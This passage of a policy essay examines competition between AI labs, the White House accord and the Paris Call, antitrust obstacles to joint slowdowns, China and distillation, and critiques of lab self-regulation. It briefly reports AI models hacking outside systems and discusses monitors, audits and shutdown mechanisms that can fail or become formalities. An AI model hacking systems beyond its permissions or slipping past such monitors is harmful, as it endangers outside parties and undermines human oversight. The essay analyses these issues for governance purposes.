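Some evidence suggests that checks give way under competition, but it is mostly indirect. Anthropic replaced its 2023 promise to pause with a looser policy and made some commitments conditional on what rivals do. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says the New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That is more serious, but Basu's summary doesn't show that the executives were worried about rivals.

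Competition can also keep pre-release reviews from getting longer. A recent executive order set up a voluntary 30-day government review of new frontier models before release, after earlier reports of a 90-day version. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that several companies might be willing to give the government more time but fear falling behind if they are the only ones to do it.

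### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Musk's xAI, also called SpaceXAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls:

| Layer | Who is responsible | What they should do |
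|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking other systems |
| Internal checking | A team inside the company | Check that the controls and monitoring work, and that the company fixes problems |
| Outside audit | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors | Receive reports from everyone above, and make sure the company fixes problems |

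This structure is sensible because the internal checkers and the outside auditor both report to the board committee, so an engineer who finds a gap in the monitoring doesn't have to rely on a research manager to pass the warning on. At Boeing, the people who knew about the worrying simulator test never told the regulator. But each layer can become a formality. The internal team might check that a monitor is running without testing what it misses, and the directors might receive a summary that leaves out the worst result.

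The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories wrote only that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated the job as finished.

The accord also does little to change the competition between the labs. A company can comply with all four layers while automating its research as fast as possible. Each company's auditors report to its own board, so rivals don't learn whether it is holding back. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set safety standards, and those meetings could eventually produce something that rivals can verify.

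### The Paris Call

On November 9, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and ten companies on the first day and said the declaration was open to new signatories. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI.

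| | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | United States | Nine, including France, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and five others |
| Outside evaluation | An auditor assesses the company's controls | Developers support it where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
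| Shutting models down | Not one of the four layers | Developers commit to mechanisms that also work during training and internal use |
| Shared limit on capabilities or speed | None | None |

The commitment on shutdowns is the most relevant to automated research, because it covers models that a lab uses only for its own work. But the signatories didn't agree on when a developer should stop a model, and the ability to stop one is useful only if someone decides to use it. They also promised to share information about serious incidents and to protect whistleblowers, which could help outsiders find out what happens inside a lab.

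The developers and governments that signed the Paris Call commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. That could be a strong promise in a country with strict standards, but it adds nothing where the government has none. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the French group CeSIA says the agreement lacks effective enforcement. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed. Google and Meta did not sign either.

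The Élysée's copy of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification as an urgent priority, along with transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Canadian copy leaves verification out of that list. Neither copy sets a deadline for a working verification system.

### Why antitrust law gets in the way

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they treat a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output, as illegal whatever the justification. A joint pause is an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so Felstead thinks a court could condemn it without considering whether it made anyone safer.

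Even if a court considered the labs' reasons, they might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' society argued that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI may be different, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought anything from a lab. But a company that relied on this argument would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

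The features that make an agreement work also increase its legal risk. Felstead discusses a scheme in which a lab whose model fails a danger test pauses and tells the others, who then pause work on similar models. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low, but so is the chance that they all do. A formal agreement would be more reliable but legally much riskier, because firm commitments, monitoring and penalties for cheating would all help to prove in court that an agreement existed. If each lab signed a separate contract with a shared auditor, the risk would fall somewhere in between.

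Labs have already been sued over alleged coordination, even without a formal agreement. On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, and asked to represent other paying customers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down when their leaders endorsed Amodei's essay, and that this made subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the July letter as an early sign of coordination. The case will make company lawyers more nervous about whatever the labs discuss next, even though publicly agreeing that a slowdown would be good is very different from agreeing to carry one out.

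On July 23, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two representatives introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. The bipartisan bill would create a narrow exemption for companies that share information or jointly delay models to address serious risks, such as a large loss of people's ability to oversee or disable AI. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay and, if sued, prove that they acted in good faith and solely to address those risks. The department could still ask a court to stop them.

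The Just Security contributors make a good case for the bill, though they helped develop an earlier version of it. Guidance from federal agencies would be quicker, but it wouldn't stop private lawsuits like the one in September. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law already leaves labs more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Miller and the Just Security contributors could both be right, since sharing test methods is much safer legally than agreeing to delay a model.

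A law requiring every frontier lab to slow down would mostly avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. It would also change the labs' incentives. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but saw no sign in June that Congress would pass such a law soon.

### China and open-weight models

Chinese labs are the most important outsiders to any American agreement. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and now lead by 4 to 6. Amodei estimates a longer lag for China, of 6 to 12 months. The UK's AI Security Institute instead measured the gap between closed and open-weight models. Just Security reports that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind on cybersecurity skills in 2025, but only 4 to 7 months behind by the middle of 2026.

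If American labs halved their speed while Chinese labs kept theirs, the American lead would shrink by half a month every month, so a lead of 4 to 6 months would last 8 to 12 months. If the American labs stopped completely, it would last 4 to 6 months.

But Chinese labs follow American ones partly by distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, says the Chinese company Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. Suppose half of Chinese progress comes from copying and slows along with the American models. If American labs halve their speed, Chinese labs slow to three-quarters of theirs, and the lead lasts 16 to 24 months. Nobody knows the true share, but slowing the leaders probably slows their followers somewhat.

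This suggests that preventing distillation could allow time for a slowdown. Labs would need to share signs of suspicious accounts, and perhaps agree to limit early access to their best models, since a Chinese lab could copy whichever model was easiest to access. Meserole says antitrust law has kept his members from even discussing how to counter distillation. The proposed exemption also covers this work.

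Open-weight models are harder to control because a developer can't take back a model that people have downloaded. Users can also easily train away its refusals, a risk that the Paris signatories acknowledge. An agreement to slow closed models therefore delays dangerous abilities in the most advanced systems, but can't remove the abilities that downloaded models already have. Safety teams could use the delay to fix vulnerable software before an open-weight model can exploit it.

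The best argument against slowing down is that, if a dangerous ability is coming anyway, people may be safer when a company that tests its models and warns software makers reaches it first. An American slowdown could also be very hard to reverse. Axios links roughly 40% of the stock market to AI, so if a slowdown weakened confidence in American labs, they might have less money to catch up.

This is a strong argument against a long halt by American labs alone, but a much weaker one against short delays. In 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Mythos and Fable for 18 days, and OpenAI initially gave GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners at the government's request. American labs still led afterwards. A lead is also useful for safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it to make time for checks.

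A slowdown of several years would need China's agreement. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thinks the United States and China could start without a global system and other countries would follow. The two countries would need to be able to check how each other's computing power is used, and the methods for doing that aren't ready.

### Who should set the pace

Many critics think the labs want protection from competitors. Trump administration officials called the labs' request for a broad antitrust exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at once. Hanley and Rao (2026), writing from a very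 different political position, call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

It is reasonable to suspect that a joint slowdown would serve today's leading labs, because it could let them keep their positions and spend less on competing. But some proposals would protect the leaders much more than others. Expensive audits for every developer would hurt small companies most. A waiting period that applies only to the most capable models would mainly burden the leaders. A limit that stops each lab from improving on its own current model would protect whichever lab is ahead. A regulator could judge each proposal by which companies it would burden.

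Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks that he shouldn't set the pace. In Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. (Altman has since said that OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding.)

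Karpf makes the most detailed argument about embedded evaluators. Karpf argues that an evaluator working inside Anthropic has none of a bank examiner's legal powers. If the evaluator earns a fifth of what nearby Anthropic employees earn, they will eventually apply for a job there. If Anthropic's funders pay them a similar salary, they depend on people with a stake in the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

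METR's published criticism of Anthropic partly answers Karpf's concern, but that concern is about what happens over several years, and METR has had employee-like access for less than two months.

The labs also reply that they have asked for a law. Amodei wants Congress to require waiting periods and outside evaluators, and Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, wants democratic decisions about the pace of progress. This answers part of Karpf's criticism, though he also objects to companies designing the rules they ask for. Asking doesn't help much while the federal government prefers self-policing, so for now the alternative to voluntary pacing in the United States is mostly no pacing. Voluntary measures are worth having unless politicians use them as a reason not to pass a law, and Sacks's response to the White House accord suggests that some will.

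Karpf would start with existing law. He cites Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, who says the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. Like the penalty in the game, liability leads each lab to slow down to protect itself, so the labs don't need an agreement. Liability is weakest against the largest risks because courts act after the harm and a company can't pay more than it owns.

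Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that even the subscribers suing the labs say they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. A binding law would address their complaint about private agreements and Karpf's complaint about self-regulation. It would still have to set limits that the companies didn't write for their own benefit and give a regulator enough access to enforce them.
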